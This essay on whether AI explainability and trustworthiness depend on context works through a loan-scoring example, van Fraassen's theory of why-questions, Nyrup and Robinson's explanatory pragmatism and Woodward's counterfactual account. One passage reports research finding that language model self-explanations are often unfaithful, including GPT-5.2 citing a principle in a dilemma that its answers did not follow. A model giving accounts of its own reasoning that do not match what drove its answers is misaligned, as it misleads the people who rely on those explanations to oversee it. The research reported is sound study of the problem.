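# Whether explanations and trustworthiness of AI systems depend on the context in which they are used

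## What an explanation of an AI system is, and what "context" can mean

Explainable AI is the branch of computer science that tries to make the outputs of AI systems understandable to people. Trustworthy AI is a related aim, common in policy and engineering standards, of building systems that people have good reason to rely on. Contextualists hold that whether something is a good explanation, or a system trustworthy, varies with context, although both terms suggest properties of the system itself, like size or speed. Some of the disagreement about this view arises because researchers use the words "explanation" and "context" in several ways.

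A bank might use a simple model to score loan applicants. The model adds an applicant's income in thousands to 5 times the number of years in the current job, and the bank approves anyone who scores 60 or more. One applicant earns 40 thousand and has been in her job for 2 years, so she scores 40 + 10 = 50, and the bank turns her down.

Four people ask why the model rejected the application. The applicant wants to know what she can do about it, or whether someone has made a mistake. The bank's engineer wants to know whether the model is computing what he built it to compute. An auditor cares less about this applicant than about the rule, especially the weight of 5 on years in a job, since a heavy weight there counts against young people. The loan officer who has to sign the letter wants to know whether to overrule the score in this case. "The score was 50 and the threshold is 60" is true,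 but it doesn't answer any of their questions.

*Beyond Technocratic XAI* (Dhar, Brandl and colleagues, 2025) sorts the people around an AI system into much the same groups: developers, operators such as bankers, validators such as auditors, and subjects such as customers. In this scheme, the groups differ in knowledge as well as goals. Developers know the technology well but the field of use poorly, bankers are the reverse, and customers know little about either. The roles can overlap, as when a developer takes part in an audit.

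### Kinds of explanation

Philosophers of science commonly start from the idea that an explanation answers a why-question. They call what is to be explained the explanandum (here, the refusal) and what explains it the explanans. Räz (2024), in *From Explanations to Interpretability and Back*, adopts this as a working definition for machine learning and distinguishes several questions a person might mean by "why did I get this prediction?" Our applicant may want to know what data the bank used, and she needs that answer if her file says she has been in her job for 2 years when she has been there for 5. She may want to know which similar applications would have been approved. Or she may want to know what the rule is and why the bank chose it over others. Räz warns that asking what she should change takes the model for granted, when the model itself may need defending.

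The most direct way to explain a model is to use one that people can read. The loan rule is such a model, because anyone who can multiply can work out every decision it makes. The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin, whose argument Räz discusses, wants institutions to use readable models for high-stakes decisions instead of explaining opaque ones afterwards, because an approximate explanation is bound to be wrong in some cases. But a familiar type of model is not always readable. In *Explanation Beyond Intuition*, Merry, Riddle and Warren (2025) point out that a large regression, which is a long weighted sum, may not be explainable, while a neural network with few connections could be.

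For models too large to read, a feature attribution gives each input a number for its share in the output, such as one for income and another for years. Even for the loan rule, these numbers depend on the reference population, meaning the other applicants we compare her with. Two well-known methods are SHAP and LIME, which fits a simple model to the behaviour of the complicated one. Merry and colleagues do not count attributions as explanations. On their account, we can learn from the numbers which inputs matter but not how the model uses them, so the numbers are at most evidence for some further claim about what the model does.

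A counterfactual explanation describes a change to the input that would have changed the result. In *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017) proposed using such explanations to help people understand automated decisions, contest them, and alter future ones. Our applicant would have got her loan with 10 thousand more in income, with 2 more years in the job, or with 5 thousand more and 1 more year. All of these explanations are correct, so a bank that prints only one in its letter has chosen for her which one she sees.

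If the bank replaced its rule with a neural network that gave every applicant the same score, the counterfactuals would stay the same, but the calculation inside might be quite different. Mechanistic interpretability research tries to identify that calculation by studying the network's internal representations and computations. Researchers look for circuits, which are parts of the network that carry out a given behaviour. Dhar and colleagues match mechanistic interpretability with developers alone, and counterfactuals with bankers, auditors and customers.

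Calling an explanation "faithful" can mean two things. In the example of the replaced model, "income plus 5 times years" still predicts every score, so it has behavioural faithfulness, meaning that its predictions match the model's outputs. It may lack explanatory faithfulness, which requires the steps it describes to match the steps the model takes.

Finally, the bank might have a language model assess the application and give its reasons. Researchers call these reasons self-explanations, which include the chain of thought, the reasoning text that a model writes before its answer. Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues (2026), in *From Plausible to Actionable*, consider self-explanations highly plausible and "questionably faithful". Their main reason is that a language model produces its explanation by the same process as any other text, without access to information about how it reached its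 prediction.

Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, have evidence that points partly the other way. They gave a language model a short description, of a heart patient for example, and collected its answer and its explanation. A second model then had to predict the first one's answer about a slightly different patient, once without the explanation and once with it. The measure is the share of the possible improvement that the explanation delivers:

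(accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

If an explanation raises a predictor's accuracy from 70% to 79%, it gains 9 of a possible 30 points, for a score of 30%. Across 18 models, up to the GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 generation, scores ranged from 11% to 37%. Self-explanations also beat explanations written by other models, even stronger ones, which Mayne and colleagues take as a sign of some self-knowledge. But 5–15% of the explanations led all five predictor models to the wrong guess. In one dilemma, GPT-5.2 let a car drive on into four men instead of swerving into four women, and explained that it was following a principle of not taking active measures. When the sexes were exchanged, it swerved into the men. The test measures behavioural faithfulness, so a high score would not establish that the explanation describes the steps the model took.

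### The contrast class

When people ask why something happened, they usually have an alternative in mind. The philosopher Bas van Fraassen based an influential theory of explanation on this point in 1980. One of his examples, described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *20th Century Theories of Scientific Explanation*, is the question "Why is this conductor warped?" The asker may want to know why this conductor is warped when another is straight, or why it is warped now when it was straight before. The set of alternatives is called the contrast class.

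The same is true of the loan. Suppose a colleague of the applicant also earns 40 thousand but has been in the job for 5 years. He scores 65 and gets his loan. Their incomes are equal, so the difference in years explains why she was refused and he was not. A neighbour who earns 60 thousand and, like her, has 2 years in the job scores 70 and also gets a loan. Here the difference in income explains why she was refused and the neighbour was not. The refusal and the rule are the same in both comparisons, but the explanations are completely different.

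For van Fraassen, context also fixes the relevance relation, which is the kind of connection the asker wants to know about. A question about the threshold of 60 might be about its cause (who set it, and from what data) or its function (what the bank wants it to achieve). Räz doubts that every explanation needs a contrast. If a model is simple enough, stating it in full answers the open question.

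### Trust, trustworthiness and reliability

The loan officer is partly asking whether to go along with the score, so trust needs to be distinguished from trustworthiness. Trust is an attitude a person has towards someone or something, and trustworthiness is what makes that attitude deserved. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Trust* adds that trust generally has three parts, as in "A trusts B to do X". For example, we may trust a plumber to fix the pipes but not to look after the children.

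Reliability is narrower than trustworthiness. In *Update Opacity*, Ferrario and Hatherley (2026) follow the US standards agency NIST in treating reliability as continued correct operation under expected conditions. The loan model is perfectly reliable at adding up, since 40 and 2 will give 50 every time, but the score may not predict who will repay, and the bank may not treat applicants fairly. Ferrario and Hatherley explain that in European policy and the related technical standards, trustworthiness includes reliability along with qualities such as transparency, accountability, privacy and human oversight. They also distinguish how trustworthy a system is from how trustworthy somebody believes it to be.

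Philosophers tend instead to distinguish trust from mere reliance. For Annette Baier, we can be betrayed by someone we trust, but only disappointed by something we merely rely on, such as an alarm clock that fails to ring. *Honesty and Its Limits* (2026) repeats her example of Kant's neighbours, who told the time by his regular habits but would have had no grievance if he had slept in. By that test, it is doubtful whether anyone can trust a loan model rather than merely rely on it, though philosophical accounts of trustworthiness differ on this point. *Healthy Distrust in AI systems* (2025) finds it unclear what "trusting" an AI system means beyond relying on it. An engineer and a philosopher may therefore agree on every fact about a system and still disagree about whether it is trustworthy.

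Reliance is also a behavior, whatever the person's attitude. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) notes that a person may have to rely on a system they don't trust much. The loan officer is in this position if the bank requires her to follow the score. Researchers call accepting a wrong output overreliance.

### Five things "context" can be

Authors who agree that explanation depends on context often mean different things by "context". Räz names the kind of model, the domain, the audience and the purpose. Merry and colleagues define context as audience, language and purpose. Ferrario and Hatherley, writing about use, include time pressure and who has authority over whom. *In Terms of Explainability* (Leue, Bairy and Schwammberger, 2026) gives one explanation two contexts, the one in which the event happened and the one in which it is explained. In its example, a man fails to get coffee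 from a smart machine, gives up, and later learns from an app that the machine was cleaning itself.

Most of what these authors mean falls under five headings.

| "Context" as | What might vary in the loan case | Dispute it bears on |
|---|---|---|
| Audience | An engineer reads the formula; an applicant needs it in words | Whether explanations that help people in one task help them in another |
| Purpose | The applicant wants to contest the refusal, or to reapply next year | The same dispute |
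| Contrast class | Refused when the colleague was not, or when the neighbour was not | Whether a fully stated question has one correct explanation |
| Inputs and setting | The bank starts using the model for mortgages, or abroad | Whether an explanation, or evidence of trustworthiness, carries over to new cases |
| The speaker's standards | One auditor accepts a year of good results; another wants proof | What it takes to call an explanation correct or a system trustworthy |

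An explanation's audience and purpose often vary together, because different people usually want different things, but they can also vary separately. The same applicant needs her file and the rule to contest the refusal, but needs to know how to reach 60 if she wants to reapply. Conversely, a change of audience may affect little except presentation. *Understanding-First AI Engineering* (2026) proposes separate explanations for engineers, decision-makers and the public, all tied to one shared body of evidence.

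Inputs and setting differ from the other kinds of context because they concern where the system runs, not who is asking. If the bank fitted its rule in a town where people stay in one job for decades, the rule may do badly in a city where they don't, and rephrasing the question will not help. Someone could accept this kind of dependence on context and reject all the others.

The speaker's standards are the least obvious kind of context. Merry and colleagues call a claim about a model verifiable if its intended audience accepts some method of checking it as adequate. They allow that some communities want a mathematical derivation and others an experiment. So two people could agree on audience, purpose, contrast and inputs, look at the same evidence, and still disagree about whether anyone has explained the model.

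### How much context decides

Context might only determine which question someone is asking. Hardly anyone disputes that it does at least this. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on explanation says it is not a problem for any traditional theory that one audience is curious about starlight and another about the photoelectric effect. The cases of the colleague and the neighbour are of this kind, and some philosophers hold that every genuine case of explanation depending on context is too.

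Context might also determine how good an explanation is. The equations of general relativity explain why the sun bends starlight to a physicist, but not to most other people. With AI systems, people can need different information, not just a simpler explanation. According to *A Framework for Generating Artificial Datasets* (2025), a good explanation for a data scientist shows the criteria the system really used, so that a bad decision is immediately obvious, while an end user needs information to check the decision against more than an account of how the model works. Studies of people using explanations are most relevant to the claim that context determines how good an explanation is.

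The most contested possibility is that context decides whether something is an answer at all, even after the asker has fully specified the question. Räz calls this kind of dependence radical and thinks it goes too far, since it might make an explanation's success depend on the asker's mood. He argues that if the applicant asks which similar applications would have succeeded, an adequate answer has to draw on facts about where the model's outputs switch from refusal to approval. Woodward and Ross (2021), in *Notes to Scientific Explanation*, identify a thoroughly pragmatic theory by its claim that the contextual element remains even when we make the context explicit.

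That test is useful on current definitions. Leue and colleagues first define an explanation as information that contributes to a target group's understanding. The loan formula is then an explanation for the engineer but not for an applicant who cannot read it. This seems to make explanation radically dependent on the audience, but if we write the group into the claim and say "an explanation for people who read algebra", the claim may be true or false for everybody alike. Leue and colleagues also require the information to be provably correct, and Merry and colleagues require both accuracy to the model and language the audience understands. Both definitions thus combine a condition that varies between groups with one that does not. Whether a fully stated question has one correct explanation is disputed, and the answer depends on whether exactly one explanation meets the fixed conditions, a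 property researchers call identifiability.

Claims about trustworthiness raise a similar problem. If trust is always trust to do something, then calling a system "trustworthy" is incomplete until we specify the task and setting, such as scoring applicants for small loans in a particular town and year. Specifying these resembles specifying the contrast class for an explanation. People who accept this can still disagree about whether the completed claim describes the model itself or only the model together with its use.

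## The view that explainability is relative to an audience and a purpose

The best-known philosophical source of this view is van Fraassen's theory of why-questions in *The Scientific Image* (1980). He holds that a statement explains something only in relation to a question, much as a person is a neighbour only in relation to someone else.

Van Fraassen represents a why-question as a triple ⟨P, X, R⟩, where P is the fact in question, X is the contrast class and R is the relevance relation. Suppose a loan applicant asks why the bank refused her when it lent to her colleague, and wants to know which feature of her application made the difference. P is her refusal, X contains two possibilities, that the bank refused her and that it refused her colleague, and R is the relation of being a feature that the scoring rule counts. Someone who answers "because you have been in your job for only 2 years"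 claims that the bank refused her, that it did not refuse her colleague, that she has been in her job for 2 years, and that this last fact bears R to the question. For van Fraassen, the word "because" contributes only the claim about R.

A question usually mentions only P, so context has to supply the rest. In one of van Fraassen's examples, a father asks his teenage son why the porch light is on, and the son replies that the switch is closed and electricity is reaching the bulb. This is impudent if the father wanted to hear that guests were coming. But if they are rewiring the house and the father is afraid he has caused a short circuit, it's the answer he needs.

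Van Fraassen denies that a complete explanation would include every such answer, using an example from the philosopher Norwood Russell Hanson. After a fatal road accident, a physician blames a haemorrhage, a barrister blames the driver's negligence, a carriage-builder blames the brakes and a town planner blames the tall shrubs at the corner. The planner takes the faulty brakes as given and considers what would have happened with lower shrubs, while the carriage-builder takes the shrubs as given and considers better brakes. Van Fraassen says that nobody can do both at once. An omniscient being with no particular interests would have all the information needed to answer any why-question, but no explanation. This goes a little further than the example supports, because the planner and the carriage-builder may both be right, and a third person could assert both of their claims. She couldn't,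 however, single out one factor as "the" cause without taking a point of view.

Some why-questions have no answer. Paresis develops only in people with untreated syphilis, and in few of them. If a mother asks why her eldest son has paresis and his brothers don't, his syphilis explains the difference. If she instead compares him with the other members of his country club, who have all had untreated syphilis, medicine can't explain the difference, and the right response is to reject the question.

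Once context has fixed the question, van Fraassen judges an answer partly by how far it favours P over the alternatives. He imagines a thousand possible outcomes, ten of which, including the actual one, have a probability of 9.9% each. A good answer might lower the actual outcome to 9% and each of the others to about 0.1%. The actual outcome is then slightly less probable than before, but far more probable than any alternative. This calculation has to ignore our knowledge that the outcome happened, since otherwise its probability is already 100%. Van Fraassen admits he can't say much about which other knowledge to set aside, and he leaves this to context too.

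### Whether anything can explain anything

In *Van Fraassen on Explanation*, Kitcher and Salmon (1987) argued that this theory accepts far too many answers as explanations, mainly because van Fraassen puts no limit on the relevance relation, R. Cani (2016), in *The Pragmatics of explanation*, reproduces a short proof by Kitcher that works for any two true statements, such as A, "Canberra is the capital of Australia", and B, "the bank refused the loan". The question is why B is true, the contrast class is B and its negation, and R is defined so that its only connection is between A and this question. A is then both true and relevant, so the theory implies that the bank refused the loan because Canberra is the capital of Australia, and it allows no other answer.

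That relation is obviously rigged, but Kitcher and Salmon also give a more natural example. Someone asks why John F. Kennedy died on 22 November 1963 rather than another day that year, and the relevance relation is astral influence. A true description of the stars and planets then seems to qualify as an explanation. Van Fraassen could exclude such cases by limiting which relations count as relevant, but Kitcher and Salmon think he would then have to accept that theories can have an objective virtue beyond fitting what we observe, which he denies.

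Lloyd and Anderson (1993), in *Empiricism, Objectivity, and Explanation*, reply that van Fraassen's account already included this limit. Following the philosopher Alan Richardson, they cite van Fraassen's statement that "no factor is explanatorily relevant unless it is scientifically relevant". Accepted science determines the candidate factors, and the people talking only select among them according to their interests. Since astrology is not accepted science, van Fraassen would reject the question about Kennedy, just as his critics do. Cani defends him in the same way.

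This deals with the Kennedy case, but I doubt that it would satisfy Kitcher and Salmon, who think some relations should not count as relevant in any context. In his formal theory, van Fraassen allows that a request for the events leading up to something might admit even "spells cast by witches" as relevant, and he leaves it to the later evaluation of answers to reject them. The limit on relevance also depends on context, because it comes from whatever science the speakers accept. Lloyd and Anderson acknowledge that a person with no scientific grounds for excluding astral influence ought not to reject the question. The dispute over how to read van Fraassen also continues. Wayne, in *Scientific explanation and disciplinary goals*, still describes van Fraassen's theory as having no restrictions on relevance, and proposes a more constrained contextualism.

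The other well-known difficulty concerns a flagpole and its shadow, or in van Fraassen's version a tower. If the sun is at an angle α above the horizon, a tower of height h casts a shadow of length

l = h / tan α

When the tangent of the sun's elevation angle is 0.5, a tower 175 feet high casts a shadow of 350 feet. We can equally well start with the shadow and calculate that the tower is 350 × 0.5 = 175 feet high. But most people would say the height explains the shadow, not the other way around. A theory of explanation should account for this difference.

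Van Fraassen responds with a story in which a tower's shadow explains its height, rather than the other way around. A French nobleman tells a guest that he made his tower 175 feet high because Marie Antoinette would have been 175 years old when he built it. That night a maid tells the guest instead that the nobleman had killed a woman he loved, and that he made the tower high enough for its shadow to cover, at every sunset, the terrace where he had first declared his love.

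Kitcher objects that the nobleman's intention, not the shadow itself, explains the tower's height. I think he is right. The intention came before the tower and the tower came before the shadow, so causes precede their effects in both stories. Cani concedes that van Fraassen has reinterpreted the original problem more than solved it. The story is good evidence that context can direct us to a different cause, but not that an effect can explain its own cause.

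### Explanatory Pragmatism

Nyrup and Robinson's *Explanatory pragmatism* (2022) develops the most explicit version of this approach for AI. They want a single definition of explainability that allows for different audiences and purposes, and they build it from two ideas.

The first is that explaining is an act of communication. An explainer gives an audience information so that they will understand something, and the explanation is good if it would have this effect on people who paid attention and made an effort. This puts no general restriction on the form of an explanation. A cheetah can run at 120 km/h because of its muscles and build, because it hunts fast prey, or because of a series of events in its evolution, and any of these might be the best explanation for some audience.

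The second idea is that understanding is the ability to draw inferences. We would hesitate to say that someone understands computers if he has memorised a textbook's worth of facts about them but can't work out that his own machine stopped because the hard disk broke. Which inferences matter depends on the purpose. Nyrup and Robinson imagine a man called Mo who says he understands his fridge, meaning that he can keep food fresh in it. When it breaks, he says he doesn't understand it, because the purpose is now to repair it.

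Together these ideas give a definition of explainability. A phenomenon, such as a model or one of its predictions, is explainable by a given explainer to a given audience in a given conversation to the degree that the explainer can give the audience the information it needs to draw the inferences about the phenomenon that the purposes at issue in the conversation require. Nyrup and Robinson hold that there is no fact about how explainable a system is apart from an audience and a purpose.

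The definition gives us questions to ask anyone who calls a system explainable. Who is the audience, and what do they need to do? What must they be able to infer to do it? What information would let them infer that, and who will supply it? Our loan applicant needs her file to contest the refusal, so a bank that sends her only the scoring formula has not made its decision explainable to her for that purpose, even if the formula is clear.

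Nyrup and Robinson describe five obstacles to explaining a model. The explainer may keep the information secret, the audience may not know the technical vocabulary, or the model may be too complex for anyone to reason about. They illustrate the other two with a system that predicts traffic jams at a road junction from camera images. Suppose we discover that it relies on a simple rule about activity in certain pixels. If the pixels are scattered over several cameras, we can't connect the rule to anything we know about traffic, and they say that the model lacks a semantic mapping. If the pixels show a car park on the other side of the city, we know what the rule is about but not why a busy car park should lead to a jam at this junction. We then lack domain knowledge, which here means knowledge of traffic rather than of the model.

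### A model that predicts recovery of consciousness

Their main case is a model that researchers in China built to predict whether patients with disorders of consciousness after a brain injury would recover within 12 months. It was 88% accurate on patients whose data had not been used to fit it, some of them at a different hospital. These patients included eight who regained consciousness even though their doctors had scored them below the legal threshold for withdrawing life support. The model had predicted seven of those eight recoveries.

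The model's makers also said, with some reason, that it had good interpretability. It is a simple linear function of only nine features, all of which mean something to a neuroscientist. Some are clinical facts such as the patient's age, and the others are brain-scan measurements of activity in known brain areas or of connections between them. Earlier studies had linked some of these areas to consciousness. Nyrup and Robinson nevertheless reach different verdicts for different purposes.

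For **further research**, they consider the model highly explainable. Neuroscientists need to compare the correlations it uses with earlier findings, which is easy with nine familiar features. A researcher might not want every feature to fit what she already knows, since one reason to use machine learning in science is to find something new.

**Deployment** is harder. A physician might have to decide whether to introduce the model at a hospital where patients differ in age, genetics and income from those in the original study. She would have to judge whether the same correlations will hold there. One of the most important predictors is activity in the default mode network, a set of brain areas whose role neuroscientists still debate. Childhood poverty, depression, antidepressants, inflammation and experience of meditation can all affect its baseline activity. Nobody knows whether they also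 affect it after a brain injury in a way that would make the predictions unreliable. Nyrup and Robinson conclude that the model is only partly explainable for this purpose, because the physician at least knows which risks to think about.

For **clinical reasoning**, a doctor has to combine the prediction with other evidence. Nyrup and Robinson suppose that a blood test for some enzyme also predicts recovery. One patient has a high score of 18 from the model but a negative test, and another has a score of 13 and a positive test. Which patient should get priority for treatment depends on how the two kinds of evidence are related. Suppose a good score and a positive test each triple the odds of recovery. If they are independent among patients with the same outcome, a patient with both has nine times the original odds. But if the enzyme is a by-product of the same brain activity that the scan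 measures, the second result may add almost nothing, and the odds stay close to three times the original. The doctor can't tell which is the case from the nine features, so again the model is not fully explainable. She may also need experience with the model that no written explanation can replace. At one hospital with a system for detecting sepsis, two specially trained nurses monitored the model and interpreted its outputs for the other staff.

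The case is a good argument against calling a model "interpretable" merely because it is small. It less clearly shows that explainability itself varies. The physician deciding on deployment can follow every step of the model's calculation, but she doesn't know why certain brain activity goes with recovery, or whether it would do so in other patients. Someone who thinks that context only determines which question is asked could say that the model is fully explained in all three cases, and that the physician is asking about brains. Nyrup and Robinson partly anticipate this objection by saying that the information an audience needs may not count as an explanation of the system. They also stipulate that the physician can't test the model on new patients first. If she could, a trial at the new hospital might tell her what she needs to know without further explanation.

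### Astrology and the word "tall"

Nyrup and Robinson face a version of Kitcher and Salmon's objection and respond differently from van Fraassen's defenders. Suppose a system predicts that a patient will not wake from a coma, and the patient's relatives, who believe in astrology, ask why. Nyrup and Robinson accept that information about the stars would be a good explanation if its only purpose were to help the relatives tell a coherent story about the illness, true or not.

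They offer two reasons not to be alarmed. First, such contexts are rare. People who ask about a prognosis nearly always want an account with some truth in it, and astrology is useless for that. Second, other words depend on context in the same way. A man of 180 centimetres is tall for a miner and short for a basketball player, and almost any size is big for something, but whether he is tall for a miner is still not a matter of opinion.

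The comparison shows that a judgement can be relative to a standard without being subjective, but it doesn't fit the astrology case very well. We measure height for both miners and basketball players, and change only the threshold. But truth no longer matters when we turn from the doctors to the relatives, so we seem to be measuring something else.

Nyrup and Robinson could answer that in every case they measure how much better the audience becomes at drawing the inferences it needs. But their definition of explainability refers to inferences about P, which here is the model's prediction. The model made that prediction from brain scans and clinical facts, and it's hard to see how learning a story about Saturn makes relatives any better at reasoning about the prediction. If it doesn't, the definition already excludes astrology as a way of making the prediction explainable, and they have conceded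 more than they had to.

They seem to make the concession deliberately. They think the real argument against astrology is ethical: giving relatives only a coherent story is paternalistic and may be manipulative, because patients and families are entitled to the truth. They would rather debate this openly than settle it by defining "explanation", partly because some people might think that a dying patient's need for a meaningful story comes first. As a result, a hospital that gave out comforting falsehoods could correctly call its system explainable for that purpose, and critics would have to object to the purpose instead. The definitions by Merry and colleagues and by Leue and colleagues avoid this problem because they require accuracy, so an astrological story would not count as an explanation of a prediction that had nothing to do with the stars.

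### Whose purposes count

Other accounts begin with the people who need the explanation. According to Nyrup and Robinson, Tomsett and colleagues (2018) distinguish roles such as creator, examiner, operator and decision-subject, and argue that a person's role determines their goals and therefore the kind of explainability they need. Zednik (2019) builds on this by matching roles with questions. An operator needs to know what the system is doing, that is, how it turns inputs into outputs. A decision-subject, such as our loan applicant, needs to know why the outputs are appropriate, which means knowing what facts about the world make them a reliable guide.

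In 2025, Dhar and colleagues developed the role-based approach into a procedure for designers to decide who needs an explanation, what it should cover and how to deliver it. They recommend explaining single decisions to operators and subjects, and a model's general behaviour to developers and validators. They also warn against sorting people by job title, since a developer, a theorist and a data scientist may all want the same thing.

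Nyrup and Robinson instead start from the purposes of whoever makes or assesses the claim that a system is explainable. In the fridge example, Mo is right to say that Jill understands the fridge if she can repair it, even if she has no interest in doing so. The difference matters when people don't want what they arguably ought to have. Suppose most refused applicants only want to know how to get a loan next time. If we start from their wishes, a letter telling them how to reach 60 points is enough. A regulator might think that applicants should also be able to detect discrimination, whether or not they have thought of it. On Nyrup and Robinson's account, the regulator can say that the system is not explainable to them for that purpose, and the bank can then dispute whether the purpose is important.

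This is an advantage, but it also helps the bank. If the bank's purpose is to reduce complaints, it can call its letters good explanations by that standard. Nyrup and Robinson's framework would reveal this purpose but give no reason to reject it, and they say explicitly that they are neutral on which purposes matter. Lists of roles have a practical advantage here, because a designer can draw one up before anyone has made a claim.

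### Understanding as the aim

Páez (2019), in *The Pragmatic Turn in Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, also thinks researchers should begin with understanding, but for a different reason. Traditional theories require an explanation to be true. Páez believes that true explanations are usually impossible for opaque models such as deep neural networks, since even someone with access to all the weights and training data could not trace a particular decision to particular paths through the network. Understanding is less demanding. Some philosophers hold that only the central claims behind it must be true, and Catherine Elgin goes further and argues that scientists often understand the world through idealisations that are literally false.

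Páez therefore recommends approximate models that people can follow. If the bank replaced its rule with a neural network that gave much the same scores, the loan officer could keep using the old formula to understand it, whatever the network did inside. He thinks such models are the best way to understand the system as a whole, and that people also need them to understand single decisions. In his view, merely knowing what a system is for, or how to use it, is not enough.

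Páez's other reasons are closer to those of Nyrup and Robinson. A science student can hope to become an expert and master the best explanations in the field, but nobody expects a doctor or parole officer to become a computer scientist, so an explanation that suits a system's builder may never suit them. Someone who has a clear explanation and proof of accuracy may still reasonably decline to trust a system, because trust also depends on her goals, her resources and her attitude to risk. Still, Páez has little sympathy for van Fraassen's theory, which he thinks lacks any objectivity.

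The weak point in Páez's argument is the claim that true explanations are unattainable. Páez appeals partly to randomness, but much of that enters during training, and once the weights are fixed, anyone with access to them can recompute how the network reached a given output. The difficulty is describing the calculation in terms a person can follow. Researchers who trace circuits are trying to do this, and if they succeed even in part, there is less reason to settle for useful falsehoods. Yao (2021), in *Explanatory Pluralism in Explainable AI*, suggests the more cautious position of assessing truth and understanding separately. The loan officer's formula might then score well on understanding and badly on truth, and she would know not to use it as evidence of how the network works.

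### Whether to keep the word

If everything depends on the purpose, we might do better to name the purpose and stop talking about explainability. Maya Krishnan poses this challenge in *Against Interpretability* (2019), which Nyrup and Robinson cite as doubting that the term is useful. A hospital could ask whether its physicians can tell if the coma model will work on their patients, instead of asking whether the model is explainable for deployment.

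Nyrup and Robinson reply that a shared definition helps people communicate. Engineers, doctors, regulators and ethicists all use the word "explainability", often with different audiences in mind, and with a common set of questions they can find out whether they really disagree. Yao would keep the word but distinguish four kinds of explanation: those that expose a model's inner mechanisms, make an output understandable, support general expectations about the model's behaviour, or justify its use in a social setting. Each kind needs its own test of success, and Yao holds that none can replace the others.

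The sepsis system partly supports Krishnan. The team behind it found that they could also build trust by involving clinicians in development and recognising the work of interpreting the model's outputs, and they questioned whether people had overemphasised explainability as a way to build trust. The clinicians wanted to know what data the model used, how the team had validated it and which decisions it was meant to support. They did not ask why a patient had sepsis, because the treatment was the same whatever the cause. Nyrup and Robinson would count answering the clinicians' questions as explainability for a clinical purpose, and they also allow a hospital to improve explainability by simplifying the system or training its staff. With a definition this broad, calling a system "explainable" conveys little until someone specifies the audience and purpose, and most of the information then comes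 from those details.

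## The view that context only settles which question is asked

When a bank says who an explanation is for and why they need it, it may only be clarifying which question it means to answer. The philosopher James Woodward defended a view of this kind in *Making Things Happen* (2003). He argued that people's interests and knowledge determine what they want to explain and what they compare it with, but the world determines the answer. Similarly, how far away Paris is depends on the starting point, but its distance from London is the same whoever asks.

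In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to 20th Century Theories of Scientific Explanation*, Woodward and Lauren Ross call this "de-relativizing" a claim. Once someone who asks about the warped conductor has said which contrast she means, whether an answer accounts for it is arguably an objective matter. Woodward and Ross say this works "at least sometimes". Contextualists can agree, and deny only that it always works.

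### What would have been different

For Woodward, an explanation tells us what an outcome depends on. We can test this by imagining an intervention, which changes one factor and affects the outcome only through that factor. Buijsman (2022), in *Defining Explanation and Explanatory Depth in XAI*, quotes Woodward's definition in full. An explanation of why Y has the value y consists of a generalisation that links X to Y, and a statement that X has the value x. It has to meet three conditions:

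1. These statements are true, or approximately true.
2. According to the generalisation, Y would be y if an intervention set X to x.
3. Some intervention would give X another value, x′, for which the generalisation correctly gives a different result, y′.

Under the rule in the loan example, the bank refuses an applicant who has an income of 40 thousand and has been in her job for 2 years. If her file listed 4 years instead and everything else stayed the same, her score would reach the threshold of 60 and the bank would approve her. So the rule, together with her details, explains the refusal. Her star sign doesn't explain it, even if she believes in astrology, because no change to it would change the decision.

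The test also works for the tower and its shadow. Raising the tower lengthens the shadow, but the tower's height doesn't change when the shadow lengthens as the sun sinks. The height therefore explains the shadow and not the reverse, regardless of what anyone is interested in.

Buijsman applies this to AI systems. Let b be the model and G a generalisation about it. G explains the output for an input X₁ if

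G(X₁) = b(X₁) ± ε, and for some other input X₂, G(X₂) = b(X₂) ± ε, where b(X₁) ≠ b(X₂).

Here ε is the amount of error we will accept. The causes are the model's inputs, so the causal order may be the reverse of the order in the world. If an algorithm calculates a flagpole's height from its shadow, the shadow's length does explain the algorithm's output.

This definition is stricter than the one Wachter and colleagues proposed, which requires only a counterfactual. Buijsman objects that a counterfactual helps only when it suggests a rule. Suppose a baseball breaks a window. The window would have survived if the Earth had been much heavier, but this is baffling until somebody adds that stronger gravity would have pulled the ball to the ground first. In one of his examples, an image classifier labels a dragonfly on a yellow shovel as a banana, but gets the same picture right if the shovel is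 red or blue. Learning this doesn't tell us when the mistake will happen again. If our applicant is told that 10 thousand more would have been enough, she will probably guess at a rule connecting income to approval, and she may guess wrong.

Even tools that produce rules can fall short. One called LORE might report that a bank refuses clerks under 26 with an income of 800 and no car, and that an income above 900 would lead to approval. Buijsman points out that this leaves incomes between 800 and 900 unexplained. A single rule should cover both the actual case and the alternative.

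Buijsman leaves out the audience's background knowledge because he thinks adding it doesn't change the underlying logic of explanation. But he wants users to be able to choose the contrast. SHAP and LIME don't let them do this, and often use the model's average output instead.

### One refusal, several correct answers

The choice of contrast can change which factor looks most important. Merrick and Taly (2019), in *The Explanation Game*, treat a feature attribution as an answer to the question of why a case differs from some reference cases. For the loan rule we can derive the numbers by hand. Take one other applicant's file and replace his details with hers, one at a time. Replacing the income changes the score by the difference between their incomes, and replacing the years changes it by 5 times the difference in years. The order makes no difference, because the rule is a simple sum. Merrick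 and Taly prove that the attribution against a whole group is the average of these one-to-one comparisons, so in a linear model

attribution = weight × (applicant's value − group's mean value).

Suppose applicants overall average 35 thousand in income and 6 years in the job, while approved applicants average 60 thousand and 4 years.

| Compared with | Mean score | Income's share | Years' share | Total difference |
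|---|---|---|---|---|
| All applicants | 35 + 30 = 65 | 40 − 35 = +5 | 5 × (2 − 6) = −20 | −15 |
| Approved applicants | 60 + 20 = 80 | 40 − 60 = −20 | 5 × (2 − 4) = −10 | −30 |

If she is compared with all applicants, her short time in the job is the only problem and her income helps her, but if she is compared with approved applicants, her income is the main problem. If she asks instead what would have got her the loan, the answer is 10 thousand more in income or 2 more years in the job, and this doesn't depend on either group's averages.

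This is Woodward's view at its most convincing. The main reason changes with the contrast class, but each answer is objectively right for its question. If the engineer, the auditor and the applicant all compare her with all applicants, they will all get −20 for years, and anyone who blames her income in that comparison is mistaken.

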